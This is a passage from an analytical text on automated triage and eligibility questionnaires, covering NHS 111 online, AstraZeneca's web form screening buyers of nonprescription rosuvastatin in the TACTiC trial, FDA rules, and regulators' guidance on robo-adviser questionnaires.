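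Turner and colleagues interviewed 32 users, several of whom had run into these limits. One had chosen fatigue as the worst symptom and wondered why the website did not also consider their breathlessness. Another had a sore throat and was worried because they had asthma, but found nowhere to enter this. Interviewees also noted that the website had no question about their current medicines. This is the easiest kind of hidden complexity to fix, because these users knew the relevant fact and wanted to give it. A question about other symptoms and long-term conditions would bring out many such facts, although the designers would still have to decide what each answer should change.

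When a caller to the telephone service has no single main symptom, the non-clinical adviser is supposed to seek clinical advice. Online, the user has to choose a symptom anyway, and difficulty choosing, which is a sign of a complex case, has no effect on what happens next. The user also can't ask for a nurse to call, because the website offers a callback only if the user's answers lead to one.

If the user picks the wrong symptom, the website will detect a danger sign only if the opening page or the questions for the chosen symptom happen to cover it. But some exclusion rules send people to a human whatever their symptom; for example, the website tells anyone asking about a child under five to phone 111. These rules work well for facts such as age, which users know and the website always asks about.

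### What users were told and what they did

The National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), which funds research for the NHS, paid for the evaluation by Turner and colleagues, who had records of 470,008 contacts with the website between January 2018 and July 2019.

| Outcome | Share of contacts |
|---|---|
| Primary care service | 43.5% |
| Emergency ambulance | 12.4% |
| Call from a 111 clinician | 11.3% |
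| Dentist | 9.1% |
| Emergency treatment centre | 8.3% |
| GP practice | 6.9% |
| Self-care | 0.3% |
| Other outcomes | 2.6% |
| Triage not finished | 5.5% |

Very few users finished with advice to look after themselves. Coverage, as defined for the worked example, was therefore close to zero, although most of the other outcomes left the user to arrange the next step. Digital Health News' *NHS 111 online hits one million triage since 2017 launch* (2019) uses NHS data and gives a much higher figure for self-care advice, about 13% of users. The two counts must have classified outcomes differently. The published categories in the second count add up to nearly 100% without one for clinician callbacks, so those users must appear under another heading. In both counts, between a fifth and a quarter of users were sent to emergency care.

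Turner and colleagues surveyed 3,728 users of the website and 795 users of the telephone line about what they did afterwards. Among website users, 67.5% reported following the advice fully, compared with 88% of callers. Within seven days, 7% of website users had visited an emergency department, compared with 33% of callers, and 1% had contacted the ambulance service, compared with 9% of callers. Nearly a third of website users had not contacted any health service, about twice the share among callers.

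If the people who answered the survey had received the same mix of advice as users in general, about 21 in 100 would have been sent to emergency care, but no more than 8 in 100 went. That would mean most people sent to emergency care ignored the advice. The comparison is rough because only 0.7% of the users invited to the online survey responded, and they were older than the website's users as a whole.

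It also leaves open whether those who stayed at home were right. Four interviewees had ignored advice to call 999 because they did not think they were ill enough. One phoned 111 to query the advice and got an appointment with an out-of-hours GP instead of an ambulance. Another went by ambulance the next day on their GP's advice. The first case looks like over-triage, but the second person may have needed an ambulance from the start or may have got worse overnight.

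Linking triage records to later emergency visits, admissions and deaths would help separate the two. Turner and colleagues recommended research with linked data and follow-up of people who had not taken the advice. Kang and colleagues' study of missed clots shows what such a design can find, but a study of NHS 111 online would also need to record whether people followed the advice. If someone is told to call 999 but stays at home and dies, the tool has not missed the case, although it might be recorded as a miss in a count based on deaths alone.

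The evaluation also compared activity before and after the website opened at 18 of 38 telephone sites. For every 1,000 online contacts, phone triage calls rose by 1.3%, a change that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval, −0.4% to 2.9%). Recommendations to use emergency and urgent care services rose by 4.2% to 6.7%. The website did not noticeably relieve the phone line and may have added to demand elsewhere. The evaluation had no comparison group without the website, so other changes in the health service could have contributed.

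Turner and colleagues estimated that a telephone contact cost £68 more than an online one, including the care people used over the next week, mainly because online users went on to use fewer services. Some of the apparent saving may therefore come from people who ignored advice they should have followed. Turner and colleagues also caution that telephone and online users probably aren't comparable.

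### When a clinician checks the outcome

At some telephone sites, a clinician re-checks certain ambulance and emergency department outcomes before the service acts on them. This second check removes some false alarms, so the question tree can be sensitive even if it raises many of them.

Suppose the tree produces ambulance outcomes for 100 people, 20 of whom need an ambulance. If a clinician speaks to all 100 and cancels 90% of the unnecessary ambulances and 5% of the necessary ones, 27 ambulances remain, 19 of them needed. Precision rises from 20% to about 70%, but the clinician misses one emergency that the tree had caught. Re-checking only the urgent outcomes can reduce over-triage but not under-triage, because the clinician never sees the cases of people whom the tree wrongly sent to self-care or a routine appointment.

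Comparing the website with the phone line gives only a rough idea of what re-checking by a clinician achieves. In Yorkshire and the Humber, 20.8% of online contacts in 2019 ended in advice to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department, compared with 17.6% of calls in 2016. The telephone records show the outcome after any assessment by a clinician, while the online records show what the website advised. Re-checking may explain part of the gap, but so may the different years and the different users. Nationally, 21% of calls in 2017–18 ended in one of these outcomes, about the same as the online share in Yorkshire and the Humber.

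For ambulance outcomes, the website has no such step and tells the user to call 999. Clinicians speak to the users who get a callback, but Turner and colleagues found problems with this handover. Staff said that repeating the questions with online users took extra time, and suggested that they be able to see the answers already given. One interviewee had expected a call within 20 minutes and waited nearly two hours. In the online records, 657 of about 50,800 callback requests (1.3%) failed to send, all from users who had reached an outcome that called for a clinician.

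### Is the question tree too cautious?

The main evidence that NHS 111 online over-refers comes from comparing its users with callers to the phone line. About 60% of the website's users were between 16 and 34, and their later use of health services suggests that their problems were less urgent than those of callers. Yet the website sent about the same share of people to emergency care as the phone line did. Five interviewees also found the advice too risk-averse, and Turner and colleagues recommended reviewing the questions to reduce over-triage.

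The usual defence is that the caution is deliberate. The website cannot examine anyone, and a missed heart attack is far worse than a wasted journey. By the earlier cost rule, if missing an emergency is 20 times as bad as sending an ambulance, up to 19 unnecessary ambulances for each necessary one would be acceptable. Low precision alone therefore does not show that the tree is badly designed.

This defence assumes that people follow the advice. For example, with invented figures, if a tree catches 98% of emergencies but only 70% of those people act on its advice, 69% of emergencies get help. If a less cautious tree caught 95% and 85% of those people followed its advice, 81% would get help. Nobody has shown that recommending fewer ambulances would make users trust the remaining recommendations more. But the effect is plausible, because two of the interviewees who ignored advice to call 999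 said ambulance crews had previously told them that the website sometimes recommended ambulances unnecessarily.

Caution explains only some of the ignored advice. Most interviewees who did not contact a GP as advised agreed with the advice, but the surgery was closed, had no appointments or could not be reached in time. To help them, the website would need to check that a suitable service was open before recommending it. Changing the medical questions would not help them.

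Studies of accuracy do not settle the dispute either. Turner and colleagues updated an earlier review of online symptom checkers and found the evidence on safety and accuracy weak and variable. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) reviewed 19 studies in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople for self-triage decisions*. Accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90.0% for symptom-assessment apps, from 57.8% to 76.0% for language models, and from 47.3% to 62.4% for people deciding unaided. The apps vary so widely that their average accuracy would be a poor guide to any particular one. Accuracy also treats advice that is too urgent or not urgent enough as equally wrong, so a deliberately cautious tool will score badly even if it misses no urgent cases.

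The strongest argument against the current design is that the website recommends ambulances without the clinician's check that some phone callers get. Turner and colleagues suggest an online chat or an instant callback for people told to call 999, mainly to reduce anxiety. This could also catch mistaken answers. But it would have to happen immediately, and the advice to call 999 should stay on the screen in the meantime, because someone who needed the ambulance could die during a two-hour wait.

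### GP request forms and the new NHS App tool

Many GP practices use online forms that patients fill in for staff to read later. A human therefore reads every case, but may still lack the decisive fact. In July 2024, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety risks in England's health service, warned in *Patient and staff concerns over GP online consultation tools* that the tools did not always let practices collect the information they needed to make decisions about a patient's care. According to Digital Health News' *Patient harm linked to GP tech is ‘underreported’, says report*, the investigators held focus groups with 35 patients. They found that the tools had contributed to safety incidents and that harm had been underreported. This kind of investigation can show how harm happens but can't measure how often it happens.

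HSSIB recommended that NHS England evaluate the risks. NHS England acknowledged the concerns and said it had already done considerable work on the tools' safety.

In July 2026, NHS England announced a different kind of triage tool for the NHS App. According to its *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, the AI tool will adapt its questions to the patient's answers, then either direct the patient to a service or give clinicians the information they need to prioritise the case. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) adds that the tool can ask for photos and writes a summary for clinicians. NHS England plans to offer it to more than 200,000 patients within a year and to every app user by April 2028.

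Adaptive questions could help the interviewee with asthma and a sore throat, if the tool asks about long-term conditions or responds when the patient mentions one. The published results do not measure this. In a trial at one GP practice in Sussex, the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29% and patient satisfaction held steady. The shorter queue does not show that the triage was correct, because a tool that wrongly reassured patients would also shorten the queue.

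UKNIP's *Health Secretary Defends NHS AI Triage Rollout to 200000 Patients* reports that clinicians will review all of the tool's advice during the trial and can override it. This check is broader than the telephone service's because it includes cases the tool rates as minor. If the trial records how often clinicians raise and lower the urgency of the advice, it could estimate both kinds of error. The estimates would be too low if clinicians saw only the tool's summary, which would omit anything the patient had not mentioned. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for a rapid evaluation of AI triage in the NHS.

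## The web form that screened buyers of a nonprescription statin

Users can ignore advice from NHS 111 online, but a form that controls the sale of a drug can block the purchase until they answer its questions. AstraZeneca developed such a form with researchers at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group. The company wanted to sell a 5 mg daily dose of its statin rosuvastatin (Crestor) without a prescription. Statins lower LDL, or "bad", cholesterol, and with it the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In the United States they require a prescription, and fewer than half of the people who should take one do.

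Five earlier attempts to sell a statin without a prescription had failed there. According to Citeline's *In AstraZeneca-Sponsored Study, Digital App Corrects OTC Statin Self-Selection Problem*, Merck tried three times between 2000 and 2007, relying on the label to tell buyers whether the drug suited them. Pfizer gave up on selling Lipitor this way in 2015, after a trial failed to show that users would check their cholesterol as directed and act properly on the result. In Cleveland Clinic's *Technology-Assisted Self-Selection for Nonprescription Statin Therapy*, Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who led the research on AstraZeneca's form, blames the earlier failures on the "worried well," people who had no good medical reason to take a statin but wanted to protect themselves anyway. He and his colleagues also point out that most consumers don't read the label.

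### What the form asks and how it decides

The user enters demographic details, medical history, current medicines, cholesterol and triglyceride levels, and blood pressure. The form then calculates the risk of a heart attack, stroke or related disease over the next ten years, with the standard equations from the 2018 American cholesterol guidelines. Cleveland Clinic's *Technology-Assisted Approach Shows Success in Pinpointing Candidates for Nonprescription Statin Therapy* gives the cut-offs for the version that the researchers tested first:

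| Ten-year risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | Refused |
| 5% to 7.5% | Accepted only with another factor that raises the risk |
| 7.5% to 20% | Accepted |
| Over 20% | Refused |

The form also refuses people who have a condition or take a medicine that makes rosuvastatin unsafe, and people who already take a drug to lower their cholesterol. These are exclusion rules, although the main one uses a calculated risk instead of a single answer. Users have to enter their waist measurement, a blood marker of inflammation or the result of a heart scan only if the form needs it, because under these cut-offs an extra risk factor can change the result only for someone whose calculated risk is between 5% and 7.5%.

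Users cannot skip the cholesterol and blood pressure questions. In the later trial, people who did not know their values got instructions on how to find them out but no other help, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Study Shows Web App Effective in Determining Access to Statins* (2024). Requiring an answer prevents a blank from being counted as normal, but users may need a blood test before they can finish. About 45% of the people who received a link to the form in that trial never completed it. Some of them may have lacked a recent cholesterol result.

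The form has three outcomes: "OK to use", "do not use" ("not right for you" in the first version) and "ask a doctor". It refuses both someone with a 3% risk, who probably doesn't need a statin, and someone with a 24% risk, who needs a higher dose than the form can offer. The second person could take "do not use" to mean that their cholesterol needs no treatment. Healio's *Web app can help patients determine if they qualify for a statin* (2024) reports that the later trial directed people who needed a high-intensity statin to a physician, so the refusal was partly an escalation.

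According to Cleveland Clinic (2024), users whose outcome was "ask a doctor" could buy the drug only after confirming that they had spoken to one. The form did not hand the case to a doctor, however, and users who ignored the advice could still get the drug by falsely claiming to have had the conversation. Requiring the doctor to confirm it would prevent this but make buying the drug less convenient.

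### Five hundred people and a second opinion

Nissen and colleagues first tested the form in *Technology-Assisted Self-Selection of Candidates for Nonprescription Statin Therapy* (2021). They recruited 500 people through advertisements, including 83 with limited literacy, and excluded health care workers. Participants filled in the form at home, then visited a research site, where they showed proof of their cholesterol and blood pressure values or had them measured. A clinician assessed them by video or phone and filled in the same form with the verified data, without knowing what they had entered. Neither the clinician nor the participant saw the result of the participant's own attempt.

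The two results matched for 481 of the 500 participants, or 96.2%. The published totals give this breakdown:

| Result of the participant's form | Participants | Clinician's form agreed |
|---|---|---|
| OK to use | 26 | 23 |
| Not right for you | 472 | 458 |
| Ask a doctor | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 500 | 481 |

Most of the agreement comes from refusals. The clinicians' forms refused at least 461 people, so a form that refused everybody would have matched them in at least 92% of cases. The participants' forms wrongly refused 14 people and wrongly accepted three. Erring towards refusal is more cautious for a drug sale, but the clinicians' forms accepted at most 39 people, so the 14 wrongly refused were more than a third of them.

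The study provides almost no evidence about escalation. Only two participants got "ask a doctor", and the clinician's form disagreed both times.

PACE-CME's *Online self-assessment to test eligibility for nonprescription statin therapy* (2022) reports that two of the three people wrongly accepted had misreported their family history. The third entered values that gave a ten-year risk of 15%, while the clinician's values gave 24%. People wrongly refused had commonly mistyped laboratory values, misreported their family history, or said they took a statin when they did not. Cleveland Clinic notes that all three people wrongly accepted would still have benefited from treatment. However, the third would have bought too low a dose and had one less reason to see the doctor who could prescribe the right one.

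Errors were much more common than wrong outcomes. 405 participants (81%) answered every question as the clinician did. Of the 95 who did not, 76 still got the right outcome, probably because another answer ruled them out anyway or because the error was too small to cross a cut-off. The same error rate would cause more wrong outcomes among people close to the cut-offs, and a form for selling statins will attract many of them.

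Because the clinician used the same form, the study mainly measured how accurately people entered their own facts. It could detect a forgotten family history or a mistyped cholesterol value. If the form didn't ask about an important condition, the participant and the clinician would usually both miss it, and their results would count as agreement. The comparison therefore cannot reveal gaps like the one in Lewis's case, where the decisive fact was not on the standard list of risk factors.

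### The TACTiC trial

Few people in the first study qualified for the drug, so it could show little about those who did. Its successor, the Technology-Assisted Cholesterol Trial in Consumers (TACTiC), ran from July 2021 to March 2023 and let people buy rosuvastatin and take it for six months. AstraZeneca advertised for people concerned about high cholesterol or heart health. Patient Care Online (2024) gives the numbers at each stage:

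| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Assessed for eligibility | 133,744 |
| Received a link to the form | 23,032 |
| Completed the form | 12,624 |
| Got "OK to use" or "ask a doctor" | 2,292 |
| Consented and joined the study | 1,196 |

The form told the other 10,332 people who completed it not to use the drug. Cleveland Clinic's *Web App Enables Safe, Effective Nonprescription Statin Use* reports that the 1,196 participants then had a video visit with a clinician who did not know their entries and assessed them using verified laboratory and blood pressure data. The clinician agreed with the form in 1,085 cases (90.7%). By the end of the treatment phase, agreement on whether to continue the drug was 98.1%. According to PACE-CME's *Web application aids consumers in self-assessment of statin eligibility* (2024), the trial required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 85% on both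 measures, and both easily met that standard.

The 90.7% concordance in TACTiC is not directly comparable with the 96.2% in the 2021 study, because TACTiC checked only people whom the form had not refused. In the 2021 study, 28 participants were in that group, and the form's result matched the clinician's form for 23 of them (82%). With so few people, the difference between 82% and 90.7% could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the form got worse.

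The 90.7% figure also counts every disagreement between the form and the clinician equally. For the 111 participants on whom they disagreed, the clinician might have rejected someone the form accepted, sent that person to a doctor, or accepted someone the form had told to ask a doctor. The first kind of disagreement could mean that the form would put an unsuitable person on the drug, while the last would lead only to an unnecessary appointment. Cleveland Clinic's count of 2,292 combines "OK to use" with "ask a doctor", so it doesn't show how many people the form told to ask a doctor either.

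Participants' LDL cholesterol fell by an average of 35.5%. Twenty-seven participants had serious adverse events, including one sudden death, but the investigators attributed none of them to the drug. This safety record reflects both the web form and checks by clinicians that an ordinary online buyer would not get. *Technology-Assisted Cholesterol Trial in Consumers (TACTiC)*, the registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, shows that clinicians kept people out of the treatment phase if they were pregnant, breastfeeding or allergic to rosuvastatin. Women who could become pregnant took a pregnancy test first.

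### The refusals that nobody checked

No clinician assessed the 10,332 people the form refused, so TACTiC did not measure how many were wrongly refused. Statisticians call this problem *verification bias*. It occurs when a study verifies only some of a test's results, so its accuracy figures describe only those results.

The table shows how many errors this could hide. It assumes that the 90.7% concordance holds for all 2,292 people who were not refused and, for simplicity, that every disagreement is a person the form should have turned away. On those assumptions, the form let through 2,079 suitable people.

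| Share of refusals that were wrong | Suitable people refused | Share of all suitable people let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 103 | 95% |
| 3% | 310 | 87% |
| 10% | 1,033 | 67% |

All three rows are compatible with TACTiC's result. The 2021 study suggests something close to the middle row, since 14 of its 472 refusals (3%) were wrong. But its participants came from the general population. TACTiC advertised to people worried about their hearts, and more of them may have been close to a cut-off.

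There is a reasonable case for checking the accepted group first, since earlier attempts failed because unsuitable people chose the drug, and only people who get the drug can suffer its side effects. But wrongful refusals also matter, because AstraZeneca argues for selling the drug without a prescription on the grounds that many people who need a statin go without one. Every wrongful refusal leaves one more of them untreated. Clinicians could have assessed a random 500 of the refusals. If 3% were wrong, the sample would include about 15 wrongful refusals and would put the true rate at roughly 2% to 5%.

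The volunteers also differed from future buyers. About half of those who qualified did not join, and the people who agreed to speak to a clinician may have been more careful with the form. Only 4.1% of participants had limited literacy, compared with 16.6% in the 2021 study. The difference in motives may matter even more, because the studies tested honest mistakes thoroughly but did not test deliberate false answers. Participants in the 2021 study never saw their result, so they could not go back and change an answer to improve it. A worried but healthy buyer who sees "do not use" can start again with a higher cholesterol value, much as the undercover buyer for Which? invented high blood pressure.

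AstraZeneca paid for both studies and helped to design TACTiC, and its staff were on the 2021 research team. There were safeguards. The Cleveland Clinic's research centre analysed the first study and independently reviewed participants' outcomes in the second, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, reviewed TACTiC's design. But the two concordance figures for the 2021 study show that the choice of whom to check can greatly change the main result, even if the analysis contains no errors.

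### Asking again before each reorder

TACTiC's participants could buy at most a 90-day supply and had to complete a shorter version of the form before each reorder. A correct first answer can go out of date because the user may later become pregnant, start a medicine that interacts badly with rosuvastatin, or have a heart attack and need a stronger dose. With an ordinary nonprescription drug, buyers have to notice for themselves that such a change matters.

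Suppose 1,000 people take the drug, and in every 90-day period 10 of them develop a reason to stop or see a doctor. If the form asked no further questions, 40 people would be taking the drug despite such a reason after four periods. If it catches 80% of them at each reorder, including those it missed earlier, only two or three would remain after the fourth check. If the users it misses give the same wrong answer every time, eight would remain. Repeating a question helps much less when users have misunderstood it than when they have picked the wrong answer by accident.

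The second form also needs different questions from the first. The first form rejects anyone taking a cholesterol-lowering drug, so reusing it would reject everyone who had been taking their rosuvastatin. A lower cholesterol value now means that the treatment is working, rather than suggesting that the user never needed it.

The 98.1% concordance is weaker evidence for this second check than it looks. Patient Care Online reports that no participant got a "stop use" warning. If hardly anyone had a reason to stop, a check that let everyone continue would have scored almost as well. According to Cleveland Clinic, 910 participants qualified at every reassessment. The other 286 may have failed one or may have left the trial. About 84% of participants had their LDL cholesterol measured again, which shows that people will do follow-up tests under this arrangement. Pfizer's trial had failed on this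 kind of step.

Re-screening reaches only buyers who reorder. In TACTiC, 7.1% of participants stopped the drug because of an adverse event, most often a muscle or joint problem. A buyer who did the same outside a trial might never reorder, and so never see a question that could send them to a doctor. Reaching these buyers would require a message to people who don't reorder. When buyers do return, the form has to check whether the original decision to take the drug still holds, and no clinician made that decision. The AI system in Utah, by contrast, renews existing prescriptions.

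### What the FDA requires

When Nissen's team began, American law did not clearly provide for such a form. A drug needed a prescription unless its label alone gave consumers enough information to choose and use it safely. In December 2024, the FDA issued a final rule for drugs with an *additional condition for nonprescription use*, a step that the buyer must complete besides reading the label (FDA, 2024). The rule was due to take effect on 27 January 2025, but Hayes (2025) reports in *Convergence* that it was delayed until 27 May.

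A company must show why the label alone is not enough and how the extra condition makes up for the label's shortcomings. The condition must ensure that consumers choose the drug appropriately, use it appropriately, or both, without a clinician's supervision. The company must also meet the usual requirements for safety and effectiveness. If the drug is already approved as a prescription medicine, the company must file a separate application for the nonprescription version and may then sell both.

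FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) gives a questionnaire as an example of such a condition. The law firm Skadden (2025) cites a more detailed example from FDA guidance of 2018, in which the consumer answers questions in a mobile app before buying, and the result must positively indicate that the drug is appropriate for them. For rosuvastatin, the failed attempts with labels would support the first part of the case, and the two studies of the form would support the second. The "Ask a doctor" outcome fits the 2018 example less well, because a user's claim to have seen a doctor is not a positive result from the questions. The company would have to justify that route separately.

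The FDA's main estimate is that a consumer saves $33.62 per purchase by avoiding a doctor's appointment, counting time, travel and fees. This gives a rough value for $c$, the cost of a human, in the earlier rule for when to escalate. If selling the drug to the wrong person causes an average loss of $1,000, the form should send a buyer to a doctor once the chance of a wrong sale exceeds about 3.4%. The FDA's range is $0 to $67.23, so the threshold could be anywhere from 0% to 6.7% if the loss is $1,000, and that figure is also open to dispute.

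The rule also limits what a company can do after approval. If the company does not apply the condition as the FDA approved it, the drug can count as misbranded, which is illegal. A company that quietly dropped a question because it put off too many buyers would therefore risk breaking the law. The company must also report failures of the condition to the FDA, but it can report only those that someone discovers, and a sale to a buyer who misremembers their family history will look like any other.

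A questionnaire can't control who takes the pills, either. FDA's *7 Things to Know* warns people not to take such a drug without completing the extra step themselves, even if a family member bought it. The front of the package must also carry an alert.

By late July 2026, the FDA had still not approved any drug with an additional condition. The FDA's *Prescription to Nonprescription Switch List* contained no statin in mid-August. Its two newest entries, from May and June, were an acne gel and a nasal spray for opioid overdoses.

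## Questionnaires and exclusions in automated investment advice

An automated investment adviser, or *robo-adviser*, asks a client questions online, picks a portfolio from the answers and usually then manages the money. The statin form had to exclude most people, whereas a robo-adviser's questionnaire sorts people among portfolios, from cautious to adventurous. Every set of answers therefore leads to a portfolio unless the designers provide a way to exclude clients. Regulators in several countries have asked firms to consider such exclusions. They differ on which facts should exclude a client and on whether a human adviser has to take part.

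### From answers to a portfolio

Robo-advisers vary in how much they ask clients. Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017) reprints guidance issued that year by staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investment advisers. Some of the robo-advisers the staff had reviewed chose a portfolio from the client's age, income and financial goals. Others also asked how long the client meant to invest, how they felt about risk, or what they spent. Many relied on the questionnaire alone. Some questionnaires left no room to explain an answer, and the staff noted that a firm may have no way to ask a follow-up question.

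The scoring can be simple. For example, a hypothetical tool asks five questions and scores each answer from one to five points. The software averages the points, rounds the result to the nearest whole number, and assigns the portfolio with that number. Portfolio 1 holds 20% of the money in shares and the rest in bonds. Each higher portfolio holds 20 percentage points more in shares, so Portfolio 5 holds only shares.

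A client who ticks the middle option every time averages 3 and gets 60% in shares. She may have a moderate appetite for risk, or she may not have understood the questions. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) warns in *FG17/8* (2017), its guidance on advice about a limited range of needs, that an answer such as "neither yes or no" may really be a non-answer, and that giving it a middle weight can put the client in the wrong risk category. The FCA also criticises risk questions that use double negatives or ask two things at once, though one of its own sample questions asks both whether the client has dependants and whether everyone would be provided for if the client died or could not work.

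A bigger weakness of averaging is that a high score on one question makes up for a low score on another. The FCA wants firms to consider how much risk a client is willing to take and her *capacity for loss*, her ability to absorb a fall in the investment's value. A client who enjoys risk may have very little capacity for loss. If the tool averages the two, it may give her a portfolio she can't afford to hold.

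### A client with a card debt and a house to buy

A hypothetical client of 32 has £20,000 in savings and owes £5,000 on a credit card at 24% interest. She wants to buy a house in two years and needs £15,000 for the deposit. She likes risk, and would buy more shares if prices fell.

The made-up tool gives her 5 points for age, 5 for attitude to risk, 5 for her reaction to a fall, 4 for experience and 1 for a two-year horizon. The average is exactly 4, so the tool puts 80% of her money in shares. With a 20-year horizon she would have scored 5 on the last question, averaged 4.8 and got 100%. The house purchase therefore moves her down by only one portfolio, and none of the tool's questions cover the card.

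Suppose she invests the whole £20,000, share prices fall by 30% and bonds hold their value. She loses £4,800. That leaves £15,200, or £10,200 after she pays off the card, and she needs £15,000 for the deposit. If she had paid off the card first and kept the rest in a savings account, she would have had the full deposit. Even if prices don't fall, the debt costs her £1,200 a year in interest, while the same £5,000 invested at a return of 6% earns £300.

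An exclusion rule would solve the problem, but a more cautious portfolio would not, because none of the five suits her. The designers could have the tool recommend no portfolio to anyone with a horizon under five years, or with debt that costs more than the portfolio is likely to earn, whatever their other answers. The questionnaire already covers the horizon, but the designers would have to add a question about debt.

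A contradiction check would probably miss her, because her answers are consistent. People can like risk, owe money and want a house at the same time. The conflict is between what she is willing to lose and what she can afford to lose, so the tool needs a rule that compares the two.

She may not need a human, either. "Pay off the card and keep the deposit in savings" is simple advice, and a tool with a wider scope could give it. Her case is too complex only for a tool that offers nothing but portfolios. The answer could also change if her card charges no interest for the next 18 months, or if she is happy to put off buying the house for several years.

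The tool should ask about these facts before turning her away. The FCA suggests follow-up questions of this kind. In its example, a client is eligible for a workplace pension with employer contributions, which is normally a reason to put money there first. The firm asks further questions and learns that he already pays in the maximum, so it can send him back into the process.

### What each regulator asks for

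Canada's provincial and territorial regulators, acting together as the Canadian Securities Administrators, published notice 31-342 on online advisers (CSA 2015). The Australian Securities and Investments Commission sets out Australia's approach in *Regulatory Guide 255* (ASIC 2016). In all four countries, the basic duty to give suitable advice is the same whether a person or a program gives it, but the guidance differs on what should happen when the questionnaire reveals a problem.

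| | Answers that conflict | Client whom the advice does not suit | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Firm may alert the client or flag the answers for follow-up | Advice must be suitable, but the guidance sets no exit points | Optional |
| Canada | Software blocks completion and flags the conflict for a call | A representative decides whether the portfolio suits | Responsible for every client |
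| Australia | Firm lets the client correct the answers, contacts the client, or filters the client out | Firm filters the client out | Optional |
| United Kingdom | Firm takes steps to check consistency | Firm makes no recommendation, and the client leaves the process | Optional |

Only Canada makes a human responsible for every case. The software may draw up an investor profile and propose a portfolio, but a registered representative must decide whether the firm knows enough about the client, whether the profile reflects that information, and whether the portfolio is suitable. At most of the firms operating in 2015, a representative always contacted the client before the firm finished gathering information. A few firms made contact only if the client's answers raised a question or concern. The CSA asks a firm that works this way to show that it has a satisfactory system for deciding when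 to make contact, in effect reviewing that system before the firm can rely on it. The CSA may also restrict the firm to simple investments.

A representative who reviewed the worked client's file would see the two-year horizon and probably stop there. They would not see the card debt unless the form or a conversation had revealed it. The clinician at Superdrug had the same difficulty with the false answers about blood pressure. The CSA does expect the process to amount to a meaningful discussion with the client, whether in person or by telephone, video, email or chat. This costs money, because the firm's coverage is zero (the software handles no case without a representative) and it must therefore have enough representatives for its number of clients.

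The SEC staff asked for less. According to the text reprinted by Morgan Lewis, a firm "may wish to consider" alerting the client when answers look inconsistent, or automatically flagging those answers for review. These steps are optional, but the adviser must by law reasonably determine that the advice suits the client's finances and objectives. Debt comes up mainly as a matter of disclosure. A firm should not imply that it provides a comprehensive financial plan if it ignores the client's debts or taxes. A robo-adviser could therefore leave out card debt and still follow that part of the guidance, although it would have to defend an 80% share portfolio as suitable for someone who needs the money in two years.

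In Australia, the firm must have a robust process for filtering out people whom the advice does not suit, but it does not have to offer them a human. ASIC gives an example of a good handover. A tool for advice on superannuation, the Australian system of pension savings, finds that a client's circumstances are slightly more complicated than usual and takes him out of the automated process. It alerts a human adviser, who can see everything he entered and contacts him. The adviser checks the information with him and looks for gaps and inconsistencies before giving any advice. This avoids the problem reported by staff who phoned users of NHS 111 online and had to repeat the questions.

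Nearly every reason on the FCA's list for leaving the process applies to the worked client. The list includes too much debt, too little in emergency savings, and a horizon too short for the funds on offer, such as three years for a fund that calls for five. In one of the FCA's sample questionnaires, for funds held in an ISA (a tax-free account), the firm asks about credit cards and other unsecured debts, whether the client has three months' outgoings in cash, and whether she can leave the money untouched for at least five years. The worked client would fail all three questions, because the card and the deposit use up her savings.

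The FCA lets firms either warn or lock out clients who fall outside the target market, so some clients can carry on after confirming that they understand a warning. But a warning does not permit a firm to recommend something unsuitable. If a client has debt that she should repay, the FCA expects her to leave the process and "be referred on as appropriate", but it does not specify to whom.

Much of this British guidance draws on European Union law. The FCA explains that, under an EU regulation, using an automated system does not reduce a firm's responsibility for assessing suitability. It also cites guidelines from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) for the principle that a firm can't give clients less protection because it offers a narrower service. The regulation makes the firm answerable for what its software recommends, but that doesn't mean a human has to check each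 case.

### When the client resolves the conflict

When a form won't continue until two conflicting answers agree, the client has to decide which one to change. The CSA gives the example of a client who reports a low risk tolerance and a goal of maximum growth. If he really fears losses, he should change the goal, but he can also get past the block by overstating his risk tolerance. Either way, the finished questionnaire looks consistent, and the software will score it as if he had given those answers from the start.

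The client in the worked example could do the same. If the tool tells her that it accepts only people who can invest for five years, she knows which answer will get her accepted. She may not consider it lying to give that answer, since house purchases often take longer than people plan. ASIC points out that clients sometimes "play around" with a tool and change their inputs, so an edited answer proves nothing by itself, but it is still a useful signal. The software could keep the first answer and hand the case to a human if an edit turns a refusal into an acceptance.

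ASIC accepts three responses when a client's answers conflict. Letting the client correct the answers works well for slips, such as typing 50 years instead of 5. Contacting the client is better when the conflict reflects uncertainty, because a human can ask why the answers differ. Filtering the client out is safest for the firm, but it also excludes people who only made a typing error.

The SEC staff noted that clients can also bypass the questionnaire's result, because many robo-advisers let them choose a portfolio other than the recommended one. Some provide nobody to discuss the choice with. A client could get a cautious recommendation and immediately switch to an all-share portfolio. The staff suggested that firms explain, perhaps in a pop-up box, why another portfolio may be more appropriate. For clients with a short horizon, firms should use an exclusion rule instead of a warning.

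Firms can settle some of these questions by checking records. Under the FCA's guidance, a firm may rely on what clients tell it unless it knows, or ought to know, that the information is clearly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. It should also compare the answers with relevant information it already holds. For example, a bank that issued the client's credit card could look up the balance.

If the card records are in a separate system that the advice business can't access, the FCA suggests that the firm tell the client so and ask enough questions to fill the gap. Otherwise, a customer may leave out her debt because she assumes the bank already knows about it, an omission that a bank is especially likely to cause.

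### Leaving debt out of the advice

A firm can also limit what its advice covers. In another of ASIC's examples, a client with $7,500 in cash uses a tool that advises only on portfolios of exchange-traded funds, which trade on a stock exchange like shares. The tool explains at the start that it gives no advice on repaying debt, meeting future expenses or building a cash reserve, and provides some general information about those options. The client accepts these limits in a pop-up message and answers questions about his circumstances. His answers fit the scope of the tool, so it lets him continue. ASIC considers the resulting advice to be in his best interests.

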